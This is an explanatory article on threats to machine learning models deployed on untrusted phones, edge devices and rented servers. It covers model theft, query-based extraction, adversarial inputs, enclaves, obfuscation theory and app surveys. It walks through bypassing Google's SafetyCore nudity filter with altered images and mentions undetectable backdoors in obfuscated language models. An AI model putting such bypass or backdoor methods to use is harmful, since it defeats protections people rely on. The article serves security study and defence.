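# Security risks of running machine learning models on untrusted devices

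## What changes when a model runs on a device its owner does not control

A machine learning model consists of numbers learned in training, called weights, and an architecture that specifies how to combine them with an input to produce an output. For a long time, companies kept most of their commercial models on their own servers and answered requests over the internet. Many models now run on phones, in browsers, in vehicles and sensors, on customers' servers, and on rented graphics processors (GPUs). The model owner is the party that trained or licensed the model. The device holder is anyone who has physical possession of the machine or administrator rights over it. A device is untrusted when the model owner cannot rely on its holder, its operating system or its hardware.

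*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI on phones, gives the usual reasons for running models on the device: personal data stays there, answers come faster, and features work without a connection. These models are no longer tiny. Google's Chrome browser stores the language model Gemini Nano on users' computers as a file of more than four gigabytes named "weights.bin". A reporter for Engadget, in *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*, found the file in a folder that macOS hides by default but the user can open.

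Running a model locally keeps the user's data off the model owner's server. It also exposes the model to ordinary computer attacks, such as copying files, reading memory and replacing software. Those attacks in turn make it easier to carry out attacks that exploit how models learn and respond.

### What the model owner ships

Huang and colleagues divide a phone AI system into layers. Input code converts raw data, such as a camera image, into an array of numbers of the size the model expects. A model file holds the architecture and the weights, often with labels or a vocabulary. An inference engine, such as LiteRT or ONNX Runtime, loads the file and runs the calculations on the processor, the GPU or a dedicated AI chip. Hardware isolation may surround these layers. The app then acts on the output. In a skin cancer app, the photograph becomes an array, the model predicts melanoma, and the app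 recommends a dermatologist.

A developer normally compiles a program before shipping it, so customers receive only machine instructions, and a rival has to work backwards from these to the program's logic. Models are more exposed, according to *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025). A model file lists standard operations in order, with the weights for each, rather than machine instructions, and the inference engine implements those operations. Writing fast implementations for every chip is expensive, so most companies use the same few engines, most of which are open source.

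A thief can find a model file by the recognisable markers that common formats carry. Free viewers display the architecture, and a copied file runs in the same public engine on any other machine. Encrypting the file hides the markers, but the model must still be decrypted for the engine to load it. Some developers compile the whole model into machine code, which leaves no separate model file, but Huang and colleagues describe a tool that rebuilds trainable models even from such binaries.

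### Four settings

When a model runs on a user's phone or in their browser, the attacker may be the user. *Amulet* (2025), a design for running models inside protected hardware, assumes this and treats the model as the only secret to protect, because the user already owns the input data. Software engineers call this kind of attacker the "man at the end". *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (2023) describes the attacker as having full control of the machine and working in a private lab with debuggers, decompilers and simulators. Protections built into the software can only delay the attack and make it harder. If the device is infected with malware, the user is a victim too. The user wants photographs and messages kept secret and the model's answers unaltered, while the model owner wants the weights kept secret.

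Sensors, cameras and vehicles are often left unattended, so a thief or passer-by can open the case, and the fleet's operator may not notice for weeks. The operator mostly cares that readings and decisions remain unaltered; the model owner, if a separate company, also cares about the weights. Small devices have little room for defences. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey which found that strong countermeasures, including the standard encryption of network traffic, were too demanding for microcontrollers. An attacker can also use a captured device to attack a model stored elsewhere. In the attack described in *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* (2026), the compromised field device holds no weights. The attacker collects its sensor readings, sends realistic queries to a model on a nearby server,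 and uses the answers to train an imitation.

A hospital or bank may run a licensed model on its own server because its data must not leave the building. The customer's administrators control the machine, so the model owner worries about copying and use beyond the licence, while the customer worries that the supplier's software will send out confidential records. NVIDIA's documentation accordingly divides responsibility among separate roles: the data owner decides which data enters the service and what the service may log, the platform operator runs the hardware and firmware, and another role is responsible for the services that check the machine and release the model's keys.

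With a rented GPU, the device holder is the infrastructure provider, the company that operates the host. Cohere's *Security Model* lists the infrastructure provider, the software layer that serves the model, the model provider and the service operator as parties in the path of a single request. Without special hardware protection, the infrastructure provider can read anything in the host's memory. The model owner and the users who send prompts therefore share an interest in preventing the provider, and any employee or intruder who gains its access, from reading that memory. They do not necessarily trust each other, since users may also want to hide their prompts from the model owner.

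### Ordinary attacks on the machine

The device holder can attack a model in mostly the same ways they could attack any other software. These attacks differ in how much equipment and skill they require.

| System threat | What the attacker does | What it can yield |
|---|---|---|
| Copying storage | Reads the app package, the disk or a memory chip | The model file, in plain or encrypted form |
| Administrator access and memory reading | Observes the inference engine as it loads the model, or copies its memory | Plain weights, even if the stored file is encrypted; users' inputs |
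| Patched software | Replaces the model file, the input code, the engine or the code that acts on outputs | Altered answers; disabled licence checks |
| Side channels | Measures timing, power use, electromagnetic emission or memory traffic | The architecture, and in some experiments weights |
| Faults | Disturbs the hardware so that stored bits flip or a calculation goes wrong | A damaged or redirected model; sometimes leaked data |
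| Physical probing | Connects instruments to chips, buses or debugging ports | Data in transit between components |
| Unlimited queries | Runs the local copy on any number of chosen inputs | Material for training an imitation; a private test bench |

Administrators and people with physical access have always had this kind of power. Microsoft's *The immutable laws of security* states that if an attacker has unrestricted physical access to a computer, "it's not your computer anymore", and that encrypted data is only as secure as the decryption key. An app that decrypts its own model offline must have that key, or a way to obtain it, on the holder's device.

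*SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a review of model theft from devices, uses an invented case to show how an attacker moves between methods. Alice downloads a health app and unpacks it, but the developer has encrypted the model. She runs the app and tries to read the model from memory, but the developer has confined it to protected hardware. She monitors the traffic between the protected hardware and the rest of the phone, but it is shuffled. She then queries the model and trains an imitation on its answers, and the developer responds by making the answers misleading. The example is not based on measurements, but it shows why a defence against one attack in the table may not protect against the others.

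### Attacks specific to models

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines the main attacks and sorts them by the attacker's knowledge. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access here means that the attacker knows the architecture and weights. The taxonomy's own definition also requires knowledge of the training data, which a stolen model file does not contain. Gray-box attacks fall between the two, as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

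Model extraction means obtaining the model or a working copy of it. The taxonomy mainly addresses extraction through queries to a cloud service, but on an untrusted device an attacker can also take the model file, read memory or measure the hardware. A copied file is the model itself, while an imitation trained on the model's answers usually only approximates it.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. The mathematics is ordinary training turned around. Let f be the model with weights θ, x an input and y the right answer. The loss L(f(x; θ), y) measures how wrong the output is. Training changes θ to make the loss small. The attacker leaves θ alone and looks for a small change δ to the input that makes the loss large:

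maximise L(f(x + δ; θ), y), with every entry of δ between −ε and +ε

For an image, ε caps the change to each pixel, so a small ε keeps the change hard to see. The gradient of the loss shows which way to change each pixel, and anyone with the architecture and weights can calculate it. An attacker without them has to estimate the direction from many queries or calculate it on a similar model. Text is harder to attack in this way because words do not change by small amounts.

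In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. The answer alone can be damaging, for instance if the data came from patients with a rare disease. Training lowers the loss on training records, so a simple and widely used method is to guess "member" if L(f(x; θ), y) falls below a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples. In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct training data. This often produces only a typical member of a class, such as an average-looking face, although Vassilev and colleagues cite work that recovered actual training samples from the weights of small networks.

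A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a sticker on a traffic sign. The model performs normally on other inputs, so accuracy tests do not reveal the backdoor. Attackers traditionally plant backdoors by adding doctored examples to the training data.

### How the two kinds of attack compound

A system attack can turn black-box access into white-box access. Vassilev and colleagues observe that extraction is often a step toward other attacks, since an attacker with the weights can mount stronger ones. Nayan and colleagues point out that even an incomplete model or a close imitation gives the attacker gray-box knowledge. A company that is not worried about competitors getting its weights may therefore still worry about fraudsters using them to work out attacks.

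System access can also let the attacker change the model. Someone who can write to the device can edit the finished model without having to corrupt its training data. Huang and colleagues review experiments in which researchers added a trigger-detecting branch to a shipped model, rewrote selected weights, or left the model intact and altered the code that prepares its inputs. These changes affect only one copy at first, so to harm other people, the attacker must get the altered version onto their devices through malware or a repackaged app. But changing one copy may be enough if the model is used to police the device holder, as with a cheating detector in a game.

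The third way that running a model on a device compounds the risks is by removing a server's supervision. A company that runs its own model can count requests, slow down heavy users and look for suspicious patterns. Vassilev and colleagues list query limits and detection among the defences against extraction, but warn that well-resourced attackers can get around them. A disconnected phone usually has no such defences. An attacker can run a million queries overnight and patch out any counter in the app. These attacks remain possible even if the weights stay secret. *Amulet*, for example, aims to limit attackers to black-box access but does not try to stop black-box attacks.

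### From administrator rights to an input that fools every copy

Suppose a company installs the same image classifier on a million phones. An attacker obtains one of the phones, perhaps by buying it, and gains administrator rights. The attacker can then copy the model file or, if it is encrypted, capture the model as the inference engine loads it. The copy may not yet support gradient calculations. Phone models often store each weight as a small integer q, together with a scale s and an offset z. Guyomard and colleagues note that this saves memory but does not protect the weights, since the approximate original weight is s × (q − z). The attacker converts the file into a form that supports gradients, works out from its inputs and outputs what task the model performs, and searches for a small image change that produces the wrong answer. The attacker can do all of this in private, then present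 the finished image to the other phones, which give the same wrong answer because they hold the same weights.

Guyomard and colleagues, of the company Skyld AI, carried out this chain on a real product. SafetyCore is an Android service that Google introduced in November 2024, and the Google Messages app uses it to blur images that contain nudity. The service's model was stored unencrypted among its downloaded files. The researchers altered three harmless pictures, and Messages blurred all three behind a warning. They state that the same method lets explicit images through, but for ethical reasons they did not illustrate this. Because all Android devices share the model, they conclude that an attacker can completely bypass the filter for any image. Three published pictures and one version of the service do not fully support that conclusion, but they do show that the chain works from end to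 end.

*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of identical copies in laboratory tests on image classifiers. Adversarial training, a common defence that adds adversarial examples to the training data, stopped none of the attacks prepared on an identical copy. A network with random elements stopped at most 5.19%, and 0.78% once the attacker had ten tries. The researchers then gave each device its own variant of the model. An attacker who held one variant fooled the others 45.51% of the time, compared with 80.03% for an attacker who held the original from which all the variants were made. Using identical copies is evidently a large part of the problem, but varying them is only a partial cure, and the researchers who reported these figures also designed the variation method.

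Many such attacks would fail at the final step, delivering the altered input to the victim's model. Huang and colleagues warn that exposing a model does not by itself make the whole system exploitable. An attacker who knows which image would fool a stranger's skin cancer app still has no way to make the stranger photograph it. Filters for messages, spam and malware are more vulnerable because they are designed to process input from strangers. Delivery can also damage the altered input. Guyomard and colleagues had to avoid JPEG compression because it removes part of the alteration. They also note that adversarial examples may stop working when the model owner releases a new version.

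### Enclaves and remote attestation

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of a processor, or a virtual machine, that hardware isolates from the rest of the device. Programs outside the enclave, including the operating system, cannot read or change its memory, and neither can the device's administrator. Many designs also encrypt this memory, so anyone who reads the memory chips directly gets only scrambled data. A model owner can place the whole model inside the enclave, but many devices have little protected memory, and ordinary GPUs are outside the enclave. Some designs therefore use partial shielding, which keeps selected layers or weights in the enclave and runs the rest of the calculation on ordinary hardware.

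Remote attestation lets a distant model owner tell a real enclave from a program that imitates one. Without it, the enclave's isolation is of little use to the owner. When software starts in the enclave, the hardware computes a cryptographic fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The model owner's verification service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If both checks pass, a second service sends the decryption key, which is used to decrypt the weights inside the enclave. Patching the software changes its fingerprint, so a device holder who does this does not receive the key.

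Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes mutual attestation, in which the model provider verifies the enclave before releasing the decryption key and the user verifies it as well. The AI company Anthropic, presenting Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), gives two corresponding reasons to adopt the technique, which are to protect weights from capable thieves and to prove that user data stays private. Everyone involved still has to trust the chip manufacturer and the approved software, but they no longer rely on the device holder's good behaviour. Whether the isolation withstands an attacker with physical access to the machine has to be tested experimentally.

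### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical proofs can establish what any attacker or defender could achieve under stated assumptions, but we can learn little from them about a particular phone. Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers can sometimes give. Most knowledge about defences is therefore empirical. Surveys of shipped apps measure how often developers leave models easy to access, but they cannot measure how often models are stolen. A case study such as the one on SafetyCore traces an attack through a real product, but covers only that product.

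Laboratory experiments show that a leak or a fault exists on certain hardware, but they often rely on equipment or prior knowledge that a typical thief would lack. Their results also do not always hold in other settings. When Nayan and colleagues tried representative attacks and defences on real-world models, some performed worse than published. Other projects had no public code or were hard to reproduce.

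The most useful evidence for a model owner deciding what to do comes from tests in which people attack a defence. These tests are most convincing when the attackers know the defence's design but did not invent it. A defence with no published break may simply not have been seriously attacked. Most of the literature proposes defences. Of the 61 papers from 2019 to 2025 that Tsiatsikas and colleagues selected, 44 present defences and 17 present attacks. About a third of the attack papers concern adversarial examples, but the reviewers classified none of the 44 defences as addressing them.

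## What theory says about hiding a model from whoever runs it

A processor runs a model by multiplying inputs by weights, so it needs the weights in a form it can multiply. Encrypting the model file therefore protects the weights only until the inference engine loads them. A developer can make copying harder by decrypting one layer at a time, scattering the weights across memory, or wiping them after use, but every weight still has to be in usable form at some point during the run.

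The argument assumes that the device holder can read whatever the processor reads, which is false if the weights are unencrypted only inside hardware closed to the holder, such as an enclave. The argument also assumes that the processor must work on unencrypted numbers, but some encryption schemes allow calculation on encrypted ones. Many developers want to avoid both special hardware and special encryption, and instead try to scramble the program so thoroughly that nobody can understand it.

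### Obfuscation

An obfuscator is a compiler that turns a program into an unintelligible one that does the same thing. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues defined this precisely in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001). The new program must compute the same function and may be only moderately larger and slower. It must also be a "virtual black box", meaning that anything someone can efficiently work out from its code, they could also efficiently work out by sending it inputs and reading the outputs. This would be ideal for a model owner, since white-box access would give an attacker no more than black-box access does.

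No obfuscator can guarantee, for every program, that a copy of the code reveals no more than queries would. The proof, simplified, uses a contrived function with a secret password and a secret reply. If the input is the password, the function returns the reply. If the input is the code of a program, the function runs that program on the password, and if the result is the secret reply, it outputs one further secret bit. Otherwise it returns zero. Someone limited to queries has almost no chance of guessing the password, and has no program to submit that would pass the test. Someone who holds an obfuscated copy can feed the copy its own code, which passes the test, and read the bit, however well the obfuscator scrambled the code.

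The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time, and even if the new program only approximately matches the old one. Under standard assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, it also holds for threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers. These circuits consist of units that add up their inputs and switch on when the sum passes a threshold, much like early artificial neurons. A perfect obfuscator for all neural networks is therefore impossible.

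The theorem does not prove that every neural network is impossible to hide. Unlike the counterexample, a skin cancer classifier has no mode in which it tests other programs against a password. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and leave open whether some useful class of programs can be hidden. *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024) makes the same point about practical software, and notes that researchers have perfectly obfuscated certain simple functions, such as point functions, which accept a single secret input and reject all others, like a password check. The theorem does not settle whether trained classifiers can be hidden, as point functions can, or cannot, like the counterexample.

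In a later essay for non-specialists, Barak considers a more modest goal, preventing anyone from reconstructing the source code of a program that is hard to learn from its answers. The same counterexample rules out any guarantee of this for all such programs.

Researchers have since concentrated on a weaker property, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2021) showed how to achieve this for essentially all programs of practical size, relying on four mathematical assumptions with a long history of study. Earlier constructions needed new assumptions, and other researchers broke several of them.

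The property only compares programs with each other, so it is not obvious how it would protect a model. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) recounts a result by Goldwasser and Rothblum that, for efficient obfuscators, the property is equivalent to "best-possible" obfuscation, meaning that the obfuscated model leaks no more than any other program of similar size that computes the same function. The amount leaked may be large or small, depending on the model. Even a perfectly obfuscated model runs, so a thief can copy the whole file and use it without understanding it.

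Obfuscation could also hide a backdoor from the customer. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes a way to obfuscate neural networks using this technique, then constructs backdoors that a recipient cannot detect even with full access to the obfuscated network.

For now, obfuscating a model would take too much time and storage to be practical. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 estimate for one secure scheme applied to a function that checks whether 32 bits are all ones. Obfuscating the function would take 23.5 minutes and produce 11.6 gigabytes, and each evaluation would take 77 seconds. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, the Zero Knowledge podcast's summary of an interview with the Machina iO team, gives more than six hours and a 50-gigabyte file for a four-bit circuit. By comparison, a small colour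 photograph, 224 pixels square, has about 1.2 million bits.

Progress has been fast in places. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) estimates that its method speeds up one step of the process by a factor of at least 2<sup>118</sup>, but another step still dominates the running time. The paper's abstract, revised in June 2026, describes indistinguishability obfuscation as "far from practical". A 2026 roadmap from PSE, the Ethereum Foundation group that hosts Machina iO, set a goal of obfuscating programs with 64 or more input bits in the third quarter of that year.

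Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues (2017) built HOP, a system that achieves virtual black box obfuscation for general programs by running them on a secure processor. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which assumes that the holder can see all of the code. HOP's security depends on the holder being unable to extract the processor's secrets.

### What the answers give away

Even if a model is perfectly hidden, whoever runs it can still see its answers, which may be enough to reconstruct it. The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each of d inputs by a weight and adds the results to a constant. If it returns exact scores, an attacker can recover it completely with d + 1 suitable queries.

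Suppose a hidden model has three inputs:

score = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 3

The attacker knows the form of the equation but none of the four numbers in it, and sends four queries.

| Query (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Score returned | What the attacker works out |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 3 | The constant term is 3 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 5 | The first weight is 5 − 3 = 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 2 | The second weight is 2 − 3 = −1 |
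| (0, 0, 1) | 3.5 | The third weight is 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 |

Zeros and ones make the arithmetic easy, but any four points that do not all lie in one plane will work, because they give four independent equations in four unknowns. Enclaves, obfuscation and encryption do not prevent this attack if the attacker can choose inputs and read exact scores.

Many simple classifiers convert the score into a probability using the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−score</sup>). The attacker can undo this by calculating ln(p/(1 − p)). In the example, the first query would return a probability of about 0.953, which converts back to a score of 3. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) used equation solving against models of this type and reported successful attacks on BigML's and Amazon's online services.

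Returning only a label slows the attacker down. If the hidden model answered "yes" for positive scores and "no" for negative ones, all four queries would return "yes", and the attacker would have to search for inputs where the answer flips. Even then, the attacker could not tell this model from one in which every number is twice as large, but the two models give the same labels, so for most purposes the difference would not matter. Rounding the scores slows the attacker less, because the equations still give approximate weights, which more queries can refine.

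Neural networks take more work to steal. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, reports that equation solving takes one to four queries per parameter, depending on the model type, and requires the attacker to know the architecture. The inputs can be meaningless, so the attacker needs no realistic data. *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) reports that matching a network with just 20 hidden units took 54,100 queries on average, which a local copy could answer in minutes.

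Newer attacks infer a network's weights from the points where its units switch on or off. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative and passes the sum on unchanged when it is positive. As an input moves along a straight line, the network's score changes at a constant rate until a unit switches on or off, which puts a kink in the score. The positions of these kinks reveal the direction of the unit's weights. The attacker then has to work out on which side of the kink the unit is active, and repeat the process for deeper layers. In 2025, *SLIP-SEC* cited such an attack as evidence that black-box reconstruction is feasible for certain models in polynomial time, meaning that the work does not grow exponentially with the size of the network.

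*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) carried out the whole process using labels alone. It reconstructed networks with four and six hidden layers, trained on small images of handwritten digits and clothing. The method recovered every unit except those that never or almost never switch. Each reconstruction agreed with the original on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. Each layer had only 16 units, whereas layers in large language models have thousands.

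Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) show in *Extraction meets Distillation* that deep layers remain difficult to extract. They gave their extraction method privileged access to the network's gradients, internal values and even parameters, which a real black-box attacker would lack. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest network, they recovered 51 to 57 units when the network used Leaky ReLU, a variant that lets a little of a negative sum through, but none when it used ordinary ReLU. They also warn that a reconstruction can match the network's predictions without having the same weights. For instance, doubling all the weights into a ReLU unit and halving those out of it leaves the output unchanged.

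Attackers have recovered parts of much larger models. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layers of two older OpenAI language models, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20. They again used linear algebra, applied to the scores that the public interface returned.

### Calculating with encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption lets anyone calculate with encrypted numbers without the decryption key. Suppose the device stores the linear model above only as encrypted versions of 2, −1, 0.5 and 3. For the input (1, 1, 2), the device can combine these into an encrypted version of 2 − 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. This hides the weights from whoever runs the device, but it also hides the result.

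Someone has to decrypt the answer. If the device holder had the key, they could decrypt the stored weights directly, so the model owner must keep the key and decrypt every prediction, or delegate decryption to a party or protected chip the owner trusts. The model no longer works offline. The owner also has to check what is being decrypted, because a dishonest holder could submit the encrypted first weight instead of an answer and get back its value, 2.

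Most proposals for homomorphic inference are designed to protect the user's data from the server. The user holds the key and sends encrypted data to the server, which applies its own unencrypted weights and returns an encrypted answer. This does nothing for an owner whose weights are on somebody else's machine. Encrypting the weights as well takes more computation. *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference* (2022) describes encrypting all of them as the most secure and least efficient choice, and proposes revealing some to gain speed. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2023) describes a scheme that encrypts only parts of the model because of the "huge runtime overhead". Even with unencrypted weights on the server, NEXUS, a system published in 2025, needed about 37 seconds on GPUs for one pass through BERT, a small language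 model by current standards.

Multi-party computation replaces the single key with shares. To hide the weight 2, the owner picks a random number r, gives r to one machine and 2 − r to another, and does the arithmetic modulo a large prime so that each share on its own looks random. Each machine can multiply its share by a known input, and the two results add up to the right product. Multiplying two hidden numbers, or applying a ReLU, requires the machines to exchange messages. The weights stay secret only if the machines do not pool their shares, so the device holder must not control enough machines to reconstruct the weights. Dong and colleagues reported in 2023 that PUMA, their system for three machines, took about five minutes to generate one token (roughly a short word) with the seven-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7B, so a 100-token answer would take more than eight hours.

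A less demanding compromise keeps the most valuable part of each layer with a trusted party and leaves the rest of the work to the untrusted device. In *SLIP-SEC*, the trusted party adds random masks to the data it sends out, because a device that saw a layer's plain inputs and outputs could solve for the layer's weights, as in the four-query example. The protocol is proven only to prevent the device from learning more than it could from queries.

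Zero-knowledge proofs can show which model was run, but they normally don't hide it from whoever runs it. The party that runs the model publishes a commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint of the weights. With each answer it supplies a proof that the answer came from those weights, and the proof reveals nothing else about them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this guarantee of integrity from confidentiality, and notes that checking a proof typically takes far less computation than repeating the calculation. A company can use the technique to show customers that it ran the promised model without handing the model over. It doesn't protect the weights from a device holder who produces the proofs, because producing them normally requires the plain weights. The zkLLM paper (2024) reports proofs of under 200 kilobytes for a model with 13 billion parameters,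 each taking up to 15 minutes to produce.

These timings come from different hardware and tasks, and later systems may well be faster. Still, an ordinary graphics card can generate tens of tokens per second with a model the size of LLaMA-7B, which makes PUMA's five minutes per token thousands of times slower. Such methods may suit a small model that makes an occasional valuable decision, but they are poorly suited to a phone's camera or keyboard.

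### Should security depend on secret weights?

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Barak makes a related criticism of systems whose designers never define what security they offer. These systems often keep their algorithms secret, which may only delay the discovery of a flaw. Ordinary testing does not help much, because attackers look for strange inputs that normal users never send.

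On this view, a spam filter or cheating detector that works only while its weights are secret is badly designed. Treating the weights as a secret key does not fix the design, because a good key is short, random and easy to replace, and using it properly does not reveal it. A model's weights are expensive to retrain, the same copy may be on a million phones, and every answer reveals a little about them.

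The objection is weaker when the model owner wants to stop competitors from copying the model. Secrecy is then the goal itself, and competitors would have just as much reason to steal a more robust classifier.

Nobody yet knows how to build a model robust enough to withstand hostile inputs without secrecy. For example, adversarial training failed against identical copies in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Experiments can measure how much attackers gain from having the weights. Until robustness improves, it makes sense to keep the weights secret to delay attackers, while designing the rest of the system on the assumption that the weights will eventually leak.

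## What surveys of shipped apps found

How soon a model's weights leak depends partly on how its developer ships them, and anyone can check how they were shipped by downloading the app. An Android app is a single package file that free tools can unpack. Researchers have collected thousands of these packages, searched them for models and counted how many of the models they could read.

### The first large survey

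*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), the survey that later ones build on, covered 46,753 Android apps, 12,711 from Google Play and the rest from two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. The team's program, ModelXRay, searched each package for the names of known inference engines and then for model files. Because 24 of 100 apps the team checked by hand followed no clear file-naming convention, the program also looked at folder names and file sizes. It found 1,468 apps with models on the device.

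To decide whether a model was protected, the program measured the file's entropy, which describes how evenly the file uses the 256 possible values of a byte. If pᵢ is the share of bytes with value i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A file's entropy is 0 if every byte is the same and 8 if all 256 byte values are equally common. Encrypted data looks random, so its entropy is very close to 8, while most plain model files scored between 3.5 and 7.5. Sun and colleagues set the threshold for encryption at 7.99 and excluded compressed files, which also look random. They counted only encryption as protection. They classed a model with scrambled layer names as unprotected because a thief can still run it.

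By this test, 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%) left their models unprotected. On 360 Mobile Assistant, which supplied 1,131 of the apps, 66% of apps with models encrypted them, compared with only 26% on Google Play. The paper also reports that 77% of individual models were unprotected, but its counts (4,254 of 6,522) work out to 65%.

The researchers then tried to capture encrypted models from memory. They ran apps on their own phones, copied large blocks of memory, usually as the app released them, and looked for the layer names that models typically contain. If the format was unknown, they looked for a block the same size as the encrypted file. Of the 866 apps that protected their models, the researchers tried 82, got the model to run in 29, and captured it in 18. That is 62% of the apps whose models ran and 22% of those tried. The paper's abstract states that the method worked for 66% of the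 apps that protected their models, which suggests a much larger denominator.

Most of the failures are weak evidence of how well the models were protected. Some apps could not be installed or monitored, and others required a regional phone number or a local bank account before they would load the model. In 11 apps, the model ran but the tool missed it. The researchers also chose the Chinese apps for variety and the popularity of their models, so the sample cannot give a reliable rate for all 866. It does show that file encryption often fails once a model is running.

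Extra layers of encryption did not help in the cases the researchers describe. A loan app encrypted each model and then encrypted the archive that held them, but the unencrypted models still appeared in memory. The developer of a malware detector left the model readable but encrypted the list of app features it takes as input, and the researchers captured that list too.

Many apps also contained the same purchased models. One liveness detector, which checks that the camera is pointed at a live person and not a photograph, was in 81 apps. Because of this sharing, the 18 successful captures affected 347 apps, about 40% of those with encrypted models. A developer who buys a shared model depends on the supplier's protection and on every other customer's copy staying secret.

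Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies and heard back from five. One had not known its models were exposed, and two said they had no practical way to protect theirs.

### Repeated copies

Nayan and colleagues used ModelXRay again on about 210,000 Android packages from the research archive AndroZoo, all dating from 2020 onward. They found about 16,500 models. Many were identical files in different apps, and removing the duplicates left about 3,000. ModelXRay could read 48.81% of all the models but only 33.83% of the distinct ones.

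Using the rounded totals, about 8,050 readable files came from roughly 1,000 distinct models, or eight copies each, while the remaining 8,450 files came from roughly 2,000 models, or about four copies each. Widely reused models were therefore more likely to be readable. The lower percentage is the better estimate of how many models lack protection, while the higher one better reflects how often an attacker who unpacks an app will find something readable. The researchers report that the readable share kept rising over the four years they covered.

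They had less success capturing models from memory. The capture tool from the earlier survey handles two file formats, and only 27 distinct encrypted models in the new collection used them. The researchers tried ten at random and recovered no complete model. They met the same obstacles as before, including apps that required foreign phone numbers and bank accounts, and the tool often failed to locate the start and end of a model in memory. Ten failures with an ageing tool are weak evidence that the models were safe, but they suggest that capturing models from memory takes manual work on each app, whereas a program can copy unprotected files from thousands of apps automatically.

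### Running a model without extracting it

An attacker may not need to extract a model's weights if they can run the model through the app's own code. In *DeMistify* (2024), Ren, Zuo and colleagues built a tool that finds the part of an app that calls its model, works out which functions to call and in what order, and then runs them on inputs the attacker chooses. The app loads and decrypts its model as usual. The tool also tries to perform any licence check as the app would.

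The researchers started with 427,471 popular free apps from Google Play, as of September 2021. Automated searches flagged 2,207 as using models on the device. After removing apps that crashed, were unreadable or had no relevant feature, the researchers had 1,511 left. The tool ran the model features of 1,250 of these without having to extract any weights. The often-quoted figure of 82.73% is 1,250 divided by 1,511, so it is a share of apps that had already passed a manual check, not a share of models.

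| How the app stored its models | Apps tested | Apps reused | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, in a common format | 401 | 272 | 67.8% |
| In a private format | 1,025 | 940 | 91.7% |
| Encrypted | 85 | 38 | 44.7% |
| All | 1,511 | 1,250 | 82.7% |

(The paper prints 274 for the first row, but its own breakdown by file format adds up to 272, which also fits the total.)

Ren and colleagues' tool failed on more than half of the apps with encrypted models, so their description of it as highly resilient to model protection is true of private formats but not of encryption. The comparison is rough because apps with encrypted models may differ from the others in ways unrelated to encryption.

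The figures in the table depend heavily on the definition of "protected". Ren and colleagues count private formats as protection, so only 27% of the apps they surveyed used unprotected models. *Mind Your Weight(s)* counts only encryption, and under that stricter rule the figure for the same apps would be 94%. A private format makes a stolen file harder to use, but it offers no protection against someone who runs the app.

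The attacker gains unlimited black-box access. To show how useful this is, the researchers took an app that estimates whether a person is smiling and trained an imitation of its model on the app's answers to photographs of faces. They then altered photographs to fool the imitation and tried them on the app. These attacks also fooled the app's own model 11% of the time when the imitation was trained on 3,000 photographs, and 42% of the time when it was trained on 24,000.

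That smile detector came from a software kit that Google supplies to developers, which points to a weakness in all of these surveys. An unprotected file may be a public model with nothing to steal. For example, one of the sample apps that Ren and colleagues list contains "blazeface.tfl", and BlazeFace is a face detector that Google has published. None of the three Android surveys separates models that a company trained for itself from models that anyone can download, so the share of developers who leave a valuable secret unprotected is unknown, and probably smaller than the headline figures. Fooling a public model can still matter if an app uses it to check identities.

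The surveys also miss some models. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that contained an inference engine but no model, presumably because they download one later. Searching for model files also misses models compiled into machine code, though Li, Meng and colleagues (*NeuroDeX*, 2025) rebuilt nearly identical models from 88 such programs in laboratory tests. They recovered only approximate models, with an average accuracy of 72%, from eight more programs whose weights had been rounded to save space.

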